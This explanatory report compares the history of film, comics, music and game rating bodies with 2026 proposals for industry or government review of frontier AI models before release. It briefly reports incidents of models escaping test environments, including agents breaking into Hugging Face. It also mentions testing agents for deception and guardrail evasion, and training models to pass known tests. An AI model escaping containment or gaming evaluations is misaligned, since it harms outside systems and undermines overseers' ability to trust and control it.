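# What industry content-rating bodies reveal about voluntary AI release gatekeeping

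## What content-rating bodies do, and how a label differs from a release gate

A content-rating body classifies films, comics, records, television programmes or video games before the public sees or buys them. The industry usually founds and funds the body itself, often while legislators are threatening to do the classifying. Hollywood's studios set up the most powerful American example in 1934, and the comics, music, game and television industries each built their own over the next sixty-odd years. In 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began planning a standards body for the most capable AI models, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

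The older bodies have decades of experience with private review before release. How much of that experience would carry over to a group of companies deciding which AI models may be released depends first on what kind of decision each body made.

### Labels and gates

A label is a rating that informs buyers but does not stop a work from being released. For example, a parent can use the M rating on a game box to decide whether to buy a game that is already on sale. A release gate is an approval that the maker must get before the product can reach its market. If approval is refused, the maker has to change the product or not release it.

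The easiest way to tell a label from a release gate is to check whether the rating body can refuse a work. Today's American film board gives a rating to every film submitted to it, and none of its ratings forbids release. Its predecessor could withhold approval altogether. A private body has no legal power to enforce a refusal, so it relies on distribution leverage, the power of theatres, shops, console makers or platforms to turn away works that lack a rating or approval. The same leverage can make a label act more like a gate. If most theatres will not book films with the harshest rating, that rating can shut a film out of its market, even though its official purpose is only to inform.

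Most of the bodies below practice self-regulation. In *Can Self-Regulation Save Digital Platforms?*, Cusumano, Gawer and Yoffie adopt a definition in which the target of regulation "imposes commands and consequences upon itself". They count an industry as self-regulating even when it acts under threat from a government. In co-regulation, a private body still applies the rules, but the law backs its decisions, so a seller who ignores them can end up in court.

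### The American bodies

The Production Code Administration (PCA) approved Hollywood films from 1934 to 1968. It was part of the studios' trade association, the Motion Picture Producers and Distributors of America, whose president, Will Hays, picked Joseph Breen to run it. According to the Margaret Herrick Library, which holds the PCA's files, the studios had to submit all their screenplays under Breen, and every film from a member company had to carry the Code's seal.

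A resolution of 13 June 1934, printed in Motion Picture Producers and Distributors of America's *A Code to Govern the Making of Motion and Talking Pictures* (1934), sets out the procedure. A production manager sent in the script in confidence and got advice back. The PCA then viewed the picture before the negative went to the laboratory for printing, and reported in writing whether it conformed to the Code, naming any theme, treatment or incident at fault. A picture that failed "shall not be released" until the studio had made the changes. The studio could appeal to the trade association's board of directors, which had the final decision. These rules applied to member companies and to any outside producer who distributed through one.

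That explicitly describes a gate. Yet in a foreword dated December 1944, the association called the same service "purely voluntary" and denied that it compelled anyone. This was true in a narrow sense, since no statute required the seal and a producer could stay outside the system. But staying outside was expensive. *Not Yet Rated* (Piepenburg, 2018) recounts that the five largest companies owned 70 percent of the first-run theatres in the major cities, and that those theatres had agreed to show only approved films. Members who broke the Code faced a $25,000 penalty. Rating bodies generally use "voluntary" to mean that no law is involved, whether or not a maker is free to ignore the decision in practice.

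According to Piepenburg, the PCA rejected outright only forty of nearly six thousand submissions between 1935 and 1945, and it later approved thirteen of the forty. Studios wrote and cut their films with the Code in mind and received the PCA's comments on the script before shooting, so the few rejections don't show that the PCA was lenient.

Piepenburg also gives figures from when the association only offered advice. It circulated a list of "Don'ts and Be Carefuls" in 1927, and in 1929 producers submitted only 21 percent of their scripts for review. By the late 1940s, the PCA oversaw 95 percent of the films made in the United States. That is a very large increase, even though the comparison is rough. One figure is for scripts and the other for films, and a Catholic boycott campaign was pressing the studios when the PCA began work.

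The Comics Code Authority came closest to repeating the PCA's design. The publishers' trade association created it in 1954, the year of Senate hearings on comics and juvenile delinquency. Its reviewers read comics before publication, and only those that passed could carry the seal on the cover, as the historian Amy Kiste Nyberg describes. In the text of the 1954 code the Comics Magazine Association of America recorded its members' pledge to abide by all of the administrator's decisions. No law required the seal. It had force because many wholesalers and newsstands would not handle comics without it. The Authority lasted until 2011, when the dissolving association donated the rights in the seal to an anti-censorship charity, according to Comic Book Legal Defense Fund's *The Comics Code*. (The charity was the Fund itself.)

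In 1968 Hollywood stopped approving films and began rating them. The studios' association, now called the Motion Picture Association, founded the Classification and Rating Administration (CARA) with the National Association of Theatre Owners. Under the Motion Picture Association's *Classification and Rating Rules* (2020), a board of parents with no other tie to the entertainment industry watches each finished film and picks the rating it thinks most American parents would pick: G, PG, PG-13, R or NC-17. Children under 17 need a parent or adult guardian to see an R film, and theatres are not supposed to admit anyone aged 17 or under to an NC-17 film. The association's members must submit every film they mean to show in American theatres. Anyone else may decline the rating, or surrender it, and release the film unrated.

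CARA says it does not decide what a film may contain, so its ratings are labels, although an NC-17 can keep a film out of most theatres. The association's own members still need a rating before they can show a film, a remnant of the old gate, but they can always get one.

Video games have had much the same arrangement since 1994, when the game publishers' trade association founded the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) under pressure from the Senate. The ESRB assigns each game an age category, from E for Everyone through T for Teen and M for Mature to Adults Only. American law does not require a rating. An Adults Only rating can also shut a game out of the market, because the big console makers and retail chains refuse games with that rating.

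Broadcasters, cable companies and film producers drew up the TV Parental Guidelines in 1996 and 1997, after Congress ordered that new television sets contain a blocking device, the V-chip. Networks and producers rate their own programmes, on a scale from TV-Y for young children to TV-MA for adults, and an industry monitoring board takes complaints. The rating appears on the screen and travels with the signal, so a parent can set the television to block everything above a chosen level, but the rating does not stop the programme from being broadcast.

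Record companies have the lightest scheme. The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) owns the "Parental Advisory: Explicit Content" mark, but the artist or record company decides whether a release carries it, as RIAA's *Parental Advisory Label* explains. The programme began in the mid-1980s. Rosen (2001), then RIAA's head, told the Senate that the uniform logo followed in 1990, after parents complained that they could not easily spot the warnings. RIAA's *Parental Advisory Logo Standards* (2025) gives guidance on when a recording should carry the mark, for companies that choose to take part.

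### Co-regulation in Britain and Europe

Britain's film trade founded the British Board of Film Classification (BBFC) in 1912 as the British Board of Film Censors. It is still a private body funded by fees, but its decisions have legal backing. Local councils license cinemas and normally make the board's age ratings a condition of the licence, though a council may overrule the board on a particular film. For home video, the Video Recordings Act 1984 made it an offence to supply most works without a certificate. Because the BBFC can refuse a certificate, it is a full release gate.

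BPI's *Parental Advisory Scheme Guidelines*, written for the British record trade, include a flowchart that shows the difference between a label and a release gate. A company decides for itself whether to put the explicit-content logo on an album, but it sends a music video to the BBFC wherever the Act applies.

Pan European Game Information (PEGI) is a milder case. European game publishers launched it in 2003 to replace separate national ratings, and it gives games an age rating of 3, 7, 12, 16 or 18. The rating's legal force depends on the country. In the United Kingdom, it has been an offence since 2012 for a shop to sell a game rated 12, 16 or 18 to anyone under that age. Some other countries let retailers decide whether to restrict sales.

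| Body | Years | Founder | Label or gate | Legal backing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production Code Administration | 1934–1968 | Film studios' association | Gate for members and films they distributed | None |
| Comics Code Authority | 1954–2011 | Comics publishers' association | Close to a gate | None |
| CARA | 1968– | Film studios' and theatre owners' associations | Label; NC-17 can close a market | None |
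| Parental Advisory mark | 1985– | Record companies' association | Label, applied by the maker | None |
| ESRB | 1994– | Game publishers' association | Label; Adults Only can close a market | None |
| TV Parental Guidelines | 1997– | Broadcast, cable and film associations | Label, applied by the network or producer | Law requires the V-chip in sets |
| BBFC | 1912– | British film trade | Gate for video; age limits in cinemas | Video Recordings Act; cinema licences |
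| PEGI | 2003– | European game publishers | Label | Varies; UK age limits on sales since 2012 |

### What "release" means for an AI model

The AI models at issue are programs whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that developers set by training the models on data. A frontier model is one at or near the highest current level of capability. That level rises as models improve, so anyone regulating frontier models must keep updating the definition. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, suggests that a standards body choose a set of benchmarks, count any model above certain scores as "Frontier-class", and update the tests regularly.

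A film is distributed as a finished product. With most frontier models, the developer keeps the weights on its own computers and lets customers send requests through an app or a programming interface. It may start with a few selected customers, and it can add filters, change the model after release or withdraw it. With an open-weight model, however, anyone can download the parameters and run them. Neither the developer nor a review body can recall copies already in circulation, so a gate can stop such a model only before its weights are released.

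Developers also use models inside the company before releasing them, and a release gate does not cover that use. Film has no real equivalent, since a film that nobody outside the studio has seen does the public no harm. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a draft bill in the US Congress under which government evaluators would test models before both internal and external deployment.

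Developers already have safety frameworks, which are published policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for (such as help with biological weapons or computer attacks) and what they do when they find them. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, counts three American states that had passed laws on these frameworks by August 2026. A framework can include a promise to hold a model back, which makes it a sort of gate. But the developer writes the policy and, unless a law or contract brings in someone else, judges its own model against it, much as record companies judge their own releases for the music sticker.

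### Why the gates are the closer precedents

A consortium that decided whether AI models could be released would be running a release gate. Hassabis proposes one in two stages. At first, developers would voluntarily share models up to 30 days before release. Later, a frontier model would have to pass an assessment before its developer could deploy it in the United States. SAFA may be weaker than this proposal, since its enforcement powers are still undefined, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). If it only publishes test results, it will be a labelling body, which would change the comparison with content-rating bodies.

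Labels such as film and game ratings protect the person who reads them, or that person's child. They suit AI risks that fall on the buyer. For example, a trustworthy rating could help a business choosing between products avoid a model that makes up facts. A label does much less about a model that could help someone attack a third party, because a warning will not deter the attacker and might even attract them. Piepenburg cites research in which stricter film ratings made films more attractive to children.

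In the 1930s, Hollywood's Code justified a gate on the grounds that films, unlike books and music, could hardly be "confined to certain selected groups", because the same theatres served everyone. It added that adults-only theatres, if created, would provide an outlet for films unfit for general distribution. A label with an age limit can therefore take the place of a gate once someone is able to control who gets in. A developer has some of that control over a model it hosts, because it can check who its customers are and refuse certain requests, but it has none over an open-weight model.

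However, only two of the eight bodies, the PCA and the Comics Code Authority, came close to deciding releases without legal backing. Both judged taste and morals, and an examiner could find a forbidden scene by watching the film or reading the comic. It is harder to find out whether a model can help someone build a weapon, and neither body had experience testing for that.

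## Plans for an industry body to review AI models before release

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to support safety research and agree on good practice for frontier models. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum pays for research, publishes advice on testing and lets members warn each other about threats and vulnerabilities. It has no authority over releases, so a member does not have to show a new model to the others first.

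Between June and December 2026, the US government and AI companies produced several plans for stronger oversight. A few would give a reviewer power over releases. Most would set standards or let someone examine a model without being able to stop its release.

### The June order on early access

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, had already signed voluntary agreements with several leading developers for access to their models before release, which the administration announced on 5 May 2026, according to the consultancy EY. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the White House was also drafting an executive order in response to Anthropic's announcement in April that its new model Mythos was very good at hacking.

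President Trump postponed a signing ceremony in May because he worried that the policy could reduce the United States' technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). The rejected May draft let the government have a model for up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14. The version Trump signed on 2 June allows 30, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

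The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs several agencies to build a classified set of benchmarks for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together.

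The order's 30 days run until the model is released to trusted partners, and the order sets no length for the period when only those partners have it. The public could therefore wait much longer than a month, although PBS described the arrangement as up to a month of vetting before public release. The benchmarks also cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered.

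The order does not let the government refuse a release. One clause states that the section does not authorise mandatory licensing, "preclearance" or permits for new models.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the government began deciding on releases anyway. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. Two weeks later OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, saying the government had requested this. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it.

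Anthropic's experience is the strongest evidence for calling this a licensing system, because the government used a legal power to restrict models the company had already released. Anthropic has since released a newer Fable model to the public. OpenAI, by contrast, agreed to a request. Center for American Progress infers that OpenAI had Anthropic's treatment in mind, which is plausible, but the group offers no direct evidence from inside the company. Either way, a developer in the summer of 2026 had reason to doubt that it could ignore the government's wishes, whatever the order said about voluntary participation. Film producers outside the major studios were in a similar position when Hollywood's trade association told them that its seal was voluntary.

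### Hassabis's proposal

Hassabis, of Google DeepMind, published his design for a permanent body on 14 July. He wanted the United States to set up either a public-private partnership under federal oversight or a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), a private body that writes and enforces rules for its own industry. He based the design on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Hassabis expects the body to need a lot of money to attract first-rate researchers and pay for the computing power to test large models. Most of that money would probably come from the industry.

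The developer of any model that meets the body's benchmark thresholds would become a "Frontier Lab", wherever the model comes from and whether it is open or closed. Models below the thresholds would be exempt, which would spare most start-ups and universities. The body would encourage Frontier Labs to publish technical details of their models, protect their computer systems, vet key staff and put enough money into safety research. Hassabis thinks the "Frontier Lab" title would carry prestige.

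During a voluntary review lasting up to 30 days before release, the body would test models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk areas. It would work with federal agencies and the US National Labs on tests that touch national security. It could also check agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, for signs of deception and attempts to get around safety guardrails. If serious vulnerabilities turned up after release, the developer would work with the body to fix them.

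The review would become a release gate once the assessment had proved "effective and robust" and passing it became compulsory. Hassabis says this could happen quickly, but he doesn't say who would judge that the assessment was ready, which law would back it, or what would happen if a model did badly during the voluntary period. As the plan stands, the developer could note the results and still release the model on schedule.

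The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter to begin with, and drop those that had become too easy. It would write the first ones in consultation with the labs and "eventually" build its own held-out tests, which the labs would not have seen. A developer that knows the questions can train a model to behave well on them without making it any safer elsewhere. But Hassabis does not make held-out tests a condition for the compulsory stage, so a law could require models to pass tests whose contents the labs still knew.

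He also suggests that the body could coordinate a slowdown in development at the Frontier Labs if the risks became serious enough. That goes well beyond what any of the entertainment bodies did. The PCA could hold back a film, but it had no role in deciding how fast the studios developed new technology. A slowdown would also affect models that nobody had yet submitted for release. Competitors would be agreeing to produce less for a time, and such agreements face close scrutiny under antitrust law.

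### What FINRA is, and how much of it an AI body could copy

FINRA is a private non-profit organisation that gets most of its income from fees on brokerage firms. It writes rules for the firms, sends examiners to inspect them, and can fine, suspend or expel a firm or an individual broker. It took its present form in 2007, when the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange merged with an older association of dealers, but its legal basis is a law Congress passed in 1938.

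FINRA gets most of its power from that legal basis. The Securities Exchange Act requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the American public to belong to it, so a firm that is expelled can no longer do that business. FINRA is supervised by a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It must file its rule changes with the SEC, and the important ones need the SEC's approval. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. FINRA's by-laws require more governors from the public than from the industry, but critics still accuse it of being soft on its members.

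FINRA is also mainly a gatekeeper for firms and people. A new firm needs its approval to open, and brokers have to register and pass exams. It does not decide which shares and funds are too risky to sell to the public. It comes closest in public offerings, where a member generally cannot take part in the sale until FINRA says it has no objection to the underwriters' fees and terms. Even then, FINRA is judging whether the terms are fair, so a company with very poor prospects can still sell its shares.

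An AI body could copy FINRA's funding, rule-writing and inspections without any new law, but compulsory membership and an SEC-style supervisor with power to overrule it would require legislation. If the body reviewed each model before release, its main task would also differ from FINRA's, because FINRA has little experience of judging whether a product is dangerous. A plan "on the FINRA model" can therefore mean anything from a voluntary association with its own rules to a regulator with state powers, depending on which features it keeps.

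### The stalled draft and SAFA

The three companies first wanted the version with federal oversight. On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body and that the idea came from Hassabis's proposal, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later The Information reported that the companies were going ahead without government oversight.

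In between, or perhaps somewhat earlier, a White House plan for a public-private AI regulator had failed. Officials had drafted an executive order to create the regulator, and it would have gone much further than the order of 2 June. Stan writes that the draft did not win enough support inside the administration. 李's article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, gives a fuller account of The Information's reporting and attributes the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Both accounts may be right, since the two executives' objections could have led officials to back away. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government got more involved.

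The result was the plan for SAFA. As the working group described it in September, SAFA would have four main jobs:

- support testing of frontier models by third parties before deployment, and set standards for it
- write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- spell out how labs should carry out the voluntary safety promises they have already made
- certify outside auditors and the organisations they work for

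None of these jobs requires SAFA to approve a model. A developer could follow the testing standard fully, get an alarming result and release the model anyway, unless SAFA also had a rule about what developers must do after such a result. The reports describe no such rule, and SAFA's enforcement powers are still undecided.

The working group had not settled whether SAFA would run tests itself, either. CAISI already does some of this work, but part of the group thought it lacked the resources for increasingly complicated models and wanted to add further tests. Nobody had decided how SAFA and CAISI would divide the work. OpenAI's own *A blueprint for a federal framework* gives a reason to keep the government involved. It points out that the federal government has classified intelligence, expertise in chemical, biological and nuclear defence, and secure computing that no private company can match.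 A purely private tester would have to get these from the government or do without them. Under the June order, for example, the benchmarks for hacking ability are classified.

Membership was undecided too. SAFA would set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. The planners did not expect to include Meta or many open-model developers in the first round, although these developers could be included later if they built a sufficiently capable model. Some people in the industry already feared that SAFA would become a barrier to competitors.

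The working group had drawn up a list of possible leaders, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. It had not yet formally approached everyone on the list. The companies hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and no launch appears to have been announced by early December.

One participant in the Frontier Model Forum's work was sceptical, telling The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by founding another organisation. 李 describes SAFA as an attempt to create a body with more power to act than the Forum. In the published plan, though, the clearest thing SAFA would add is certification of auditors. Auditors who could lose their certificates would have a reason to be strict, if companies agreed to hire only certified auditors.

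### The White House commitments of 29 September

Five days after the SAFA report, six companies signed a separate set of promises at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. The signatories included the two executives said to have helped stop the draft order. Microsoft, a founder of the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign.

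The document has gone by two names. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that Trump published it as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" and that "super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI in general. Other writers, including Duball (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*) and Londono (*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, 2026), call it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The two names almost certainly refer to one agreement, because Duball describes the same White House meeting, six signers and four-part plan as the accounts of the accord.

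The agreement asks each company that trains and deploys frontier models to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how well it follows its developer's intentions, during training as well as after deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
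3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and sees that the company acts on them.

The line about breaking into systems was topical because Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models got out of their test environments. In one of them, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and code.

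This system is more like a company's financial controls than film review. The outside auditor checks whether the company's monitoring works, and nobody outside the company has to decide whether a particular model should be released. Unlike a check just before release, the controls apply during training, so they can catch a dangerous model that the developer is only using internally. But if the auditor reports that the controls are failing, the company's own board still decides what to do.

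Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord creates no legal duties, and Duball notes that the White House announced no way to enforce it, though the text mentions that laws or regulations might eventually make sense. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters the pact was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the work as finished. Zuckerberg also called it a start. Londono, at the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the commitments as a step toward self-regulation but thought they left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm.

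The accord had no dates. The companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, which the White House announced on 3 December. By 31 December each company is to have an internal safety team, an external auditor and a published timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should "aim" to have held a meeting of the independent board committee. These details come from Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, who adds that the pledges remain voluntary and that no deadline exists for the auditors to finish their work. (The December list names SpaceX where the September one had xAI.)

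The companies have to hire auditors by the end of the year, and SAFA, which is supposed to certify auditors, may not exist by then. The first auditors will probably start work without a common standard for who is qualified or what they should check. The companies promised in September to meet regularly and set shared standards, and they could eventually do this through SAFA. But the accord and SAFA are separate projects, and three of the accord's six signers, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, are not among SAFA's founders.

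### Rival designs

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a federal agency with the power to block releases, even though his company is helping to plan SAFA. His November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and government power to block risky training. He would make developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Such an agency would not depend on the goodwill of member companies, and it could act before a model was finished. Sacks dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning the rules would end up serving the companies that asked for them.

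The Center for American Progress also wants Congress to legislate, but it is more worried about the government than Amodei appears to be. It would let the executive branch restrict a model only temporarily, and only with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the decision. It fears that under the present arrangement an administration could secretly favour one company's model over a rival's, or give a political ally early access as a "trusted partner". A private body might avoid that danger, but it would introduce the risk of companies judging themselves.

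Mark Thomas has proposed an SRO that developers would have to join, a requirement that FINRA has and SAFA lacks. If a company that left the SRO also had to leave the market, the SRO could enforce rules the company disliked, which a voluntary club can't do for long. To act as a release gate, the SRO would also need a rule that members get approval for each model. FINRA, for example, has wide powers over its members but leaves most of their products alone.

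Dean Ball, a policy writer who later advised the White House on AI, prefers several private certifiers to one industry body. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he proposes that the government license and oversee private organisations, which would set standards and certify developers that chose to take part. To encourage developers to join, the scheme would protect certified ones from some lawsuits over what their customers do with their models. Developers could still release models without certification, but they wouldn't get this protection. The risk is that certifiers compete for customers by being lenient, so a lot depends on how willing the government is to take a licence away.

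Altman has called for an international forum. On 23 September he told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down, and he asked for national and international standards for frontier AI. A day earlier, 21 countries and the European Union had called for international oversight. Stan reports that OpenAI has also asked Washington to lead a global effort on standards for AI systems that improve themselves. No American body can, on its own, prevent a developer abroad from releasing a model that American reviewers would have stopped. An international forum could help, but national governments would still have to decide whether to enforce its standards.

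The least restrictive proposal appeared in *ProMarket*, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, and would give AI products film-style ratings. Like CARA's ratings, these would be labels, and they would not keep a dangerous model off the market unless app stores, cloud companies or other distributors refused to carry models with the worst rating.

| Plan | Would it decide on releases? | What would bind developers |
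|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | No | Nothing beyond membership |
| June 2026 order | No, on paper | Voluntary, though the government has used export controls separately |
| Hassabis, first stage | No; reviews models before release | Voluntary |
| Hassabis, second stage | Yes, for the US market | A legal requirement, not yet specified |
| SAFA | Not on the published plan | Undecided |
| White House accord | No; audits each company's controls | "Morally binding" promises |
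| Amodei's federal agency | Yes | Law |
| Center for American Progress | Yes, by temporary restriction | Law, with court review |
| Thomas's SRO | Only if its rules required approval | Compulsory membership |
| Ball's private certifiers | No | Protection from some lawsuits |
| Altman's international forum | No; sets standards | Whatever governments adopt |
| *ProMarket* ratings | No; a label | Distributors' choices, if any |

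## Why industries set up rating bodies: the threat of law

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned SAFA in the months when the White House drafted and then dropped an order to create a federal AI regulator. Entertainment companies founded their rating bodies in similar circumstances. In five American cases, the public became alarmed about what children were watching, reading or hearing. A law began to look likely, and within months the industry announced its own scheme.

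### Film, 1907–1934

Chicago created the first municipal film censorship board in 1907, and other cities and several states soon had their own, according to the historian Koppes in *Show Stoppers*. Ohio's board approved only films it judged "moral, educational or amusing and harmless". The film distributor Mutual challenged the Ohio law and lost. In *Mutual Film Corporation v. Industrial Commission of Ohio* (1915), the U.S. Supreme Court called film exhibition "a business pure and simple" and held that the free-speech guarantee in Ohio's constitution did not protect it. The ruling stood until 1952, so film companies could not count on the courts to stop censorship before then.

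Cusumano and colleagues explain that the studios founded their trade association in 1922 largely to prevent more censorship and replace the patchwork of local rules. Its first big fight was a Massachusetts referendum on a state censorship board, and it reportedly spent $150,000 campaigning against the board. Voters rejected the board by 563,173 to 208,252, and no state passed a major film censorship law afterwards. Industries have less reason to restrain themselves when they can defeat proposed laws this way.

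During the Depression, campaigning was no longer enough. Weekly attendance fell from an estimated 80 million in 1930 to 55 million in 1933, and the studios tried to win audiences back with films about sex and gangsters. Catholic leaders responded by founding the Legion of Decency, whose members pledged to stay away from immoral films. Koppes estimates that the boycott cut receipts at neighbourhood theatres by 15 to 20 percent.

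The film industry also faced a threat from the federal government. Under the National Industrial Recovery Act, President Roosevelt's administration was writing legally binding codes for whole industries, and members of Congress were considering federal censorship of films. Reason's *A Code Is Born*, adapted from a book by the historian Thomas Doherty, describes a White House meeting on 8 December 1933 from which the film executives emerged "very glum". In January, the official in charge of the industry's code, Sol Rosenblatt, told a Hollywood audience that he opposed government regulation of film content but expected "plenty of trouble" if the industry ignored its critics.

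Days later the trade association put Joseph Breen in charge of reviewing films. A jury of producers could still overrule him, and did so twice in his first two months. Koppes points out that each juror knew he might soon need the others' votes for a film of his own. On 13 June 1934 the association replaced this system with the PCA and sent appeals to the association's board in New York.

The studios may have overestimated the federal threat. Breen wrote to a bishop in September 1933 that there was "more than a fighting chance" of Roosevelt using his new powers, and Reason describes Catholic campaigners as feeding Hollywood's fears. Maltby, in *The Production Code and the Hays Office*, compares the official version of events to a Hollywood script in which Breen and the Legion rescue a fallen woman from sin and federal censorship. One of the Catholic negotiators said that Will Hays, the association's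 president, privately welcomed the campaign. The campaign helped him control the studios. A trade association's staff gain power when members submit to review, so they have a motive to make a law sound likely. Even so, *Investigation of concentration of economic power* (1940), a US government study, credited the stricter Code with defeating a renewed attempt to write censorship clauses into the law.

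### Comics, 1954

In April 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham told a Senate subcommittee that Hitler was "a beginner compared to the comic-book industry". Most other experts disagreed with him about the link between comics and delinquency, but many Americans thought it was obvious (Hastings, *The Senate Comic Book Hearings of 1954*, 2022). On 7 September, seventeen publishers announced a new association that they said represented 90 percent of the industry's output (Comics Forum, *Operation Clean Up*, 2013). The association adopted its code on 26 October.

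It is hard to say how likely a federal law was. The subcommittee's chairman opened the hearings by denying that he and his colleagues were "blue-nosed censors", and their report in March 1955 rejected government censorship. But they also warned that there were "other ways and means" to protect children if self-regulation failed, according to an introduction to the Comics Magazine Association of America code on the website History Matters. Some states did pass laws. In 1955 Connecticut banned the sale of crime and horror comics to anyone under eighteen, and California banned wholesalers from forcing newsdealers to take horror comics as part of a bundle. Both laws came after the code, so the code didn't protect publishers from legislation everywhere.

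Figures in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Juvenile Delinquency* (1955) help explain why most publishers accepted strict rules. Crime and horror comics made up about 20 percent of output and brought in about $18 million of the roughly $90 million the industry grossed each year. The code banned horror and restricted crime stories, so most of the loss fell on a few specialists such as William Gaines, whom it soon drove out of comics. Publishers of superheroes and teenage comedies could protect their own sales while giving up little.

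### Film ratings in 1968 and record stickers in 1985

By 1968 the Supreme Court had extended free-speech protection to films and made it much harder for censorship boards to ban them. On 22 April that year, in *Ginsberg v. New York*, it upheld the conviction of a shopkeeper who had sold magazines with nude pictures to a sixteen-year-old. A state could therefore keep some material from minors even if adults had a right to buy it. The same day, in *Interstate Circuit v. Dallas*, the Court struck down a city ordinance that let a board classify films as unsuitable for people under sixteen, but only because the board's standards were too vague. Cities could now try to write classification laws with standards precise enough to survive.

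The film industry began issuing its own age ratings on 1 November. The original categories were G, M, R and X. Children under sixteen needed a parent or guardian for an R film and could not see an X film. The Court had just left cities free to try similar age limits.

The legal threat to the record companies was weaker. The Parents Music Resource Center, whose founders included the wives of several prominent politicians, began campaigning for record ratings in 1985. The Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on 19 September, but its chairman said he was not promoting legislation. The companies still agreed on 1 November to label explicit records or print the lyrics on the sleeve. They were also backing a bill in Congress that would put a levy on blank tapes and recorders to compensate them for home copying. Some musicians accused them of agreeing to labels to get the bill passed. That motive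 is hard to prove, but an industry that wants something from legislators has a reason to please them even when they aren't threatening a law.

### Video games, 1993–94

In September 1993, Sega began rating the games for its consoles as suitable for general audiences, players 13 and over, or players 17 and over. Maher (2021) writes in *The Ratings Game, Part 3* that the scheme failed to become the industry standard because Nintendo would not join anything its rival had created. At a hearing on 9 December, Senators Joseph Lieberman and Herb Kohl told the industry to rate its own games or have the government do it.

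The Software Publishers Association, which mostly represented makers of computer software, called a meeting in January. Participants shouted at each other, and many wanted to ignore the senators' threat because a rating law might well have been unconstitutional. Jack Heistand, an executive at Electronic Arts, instead quietly brought together five console makers and two game publishers. On 3 February, Lieberman introduced a bill for a presidential commission that would set up a permanent government rating body. He promised to drop the bill if the industry rated its own games well enough. Heistand's group promised ratings on every new game released after 31 October, founded a trade association in April and hired the psychologist who had run Sega's ratings board to head the ESRB.

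The software publishers responded with a rival scheme, the Recreational Software Advisory Council (RSAC). Members filled in a questionnaire about their own games, and the labels gave levels of violence, sex and bad language without recommending an age. Lieberman was unimpressed, but he had come to like Heistand and stopped mentioning legislation to him.

| Case | Event that made a law or official action look likely | Industry's answer | Interval |
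|---|---|---|---|
| Film | White House meeting, 8 December 1933 | PCA created, 13 June 1934 | Six months |
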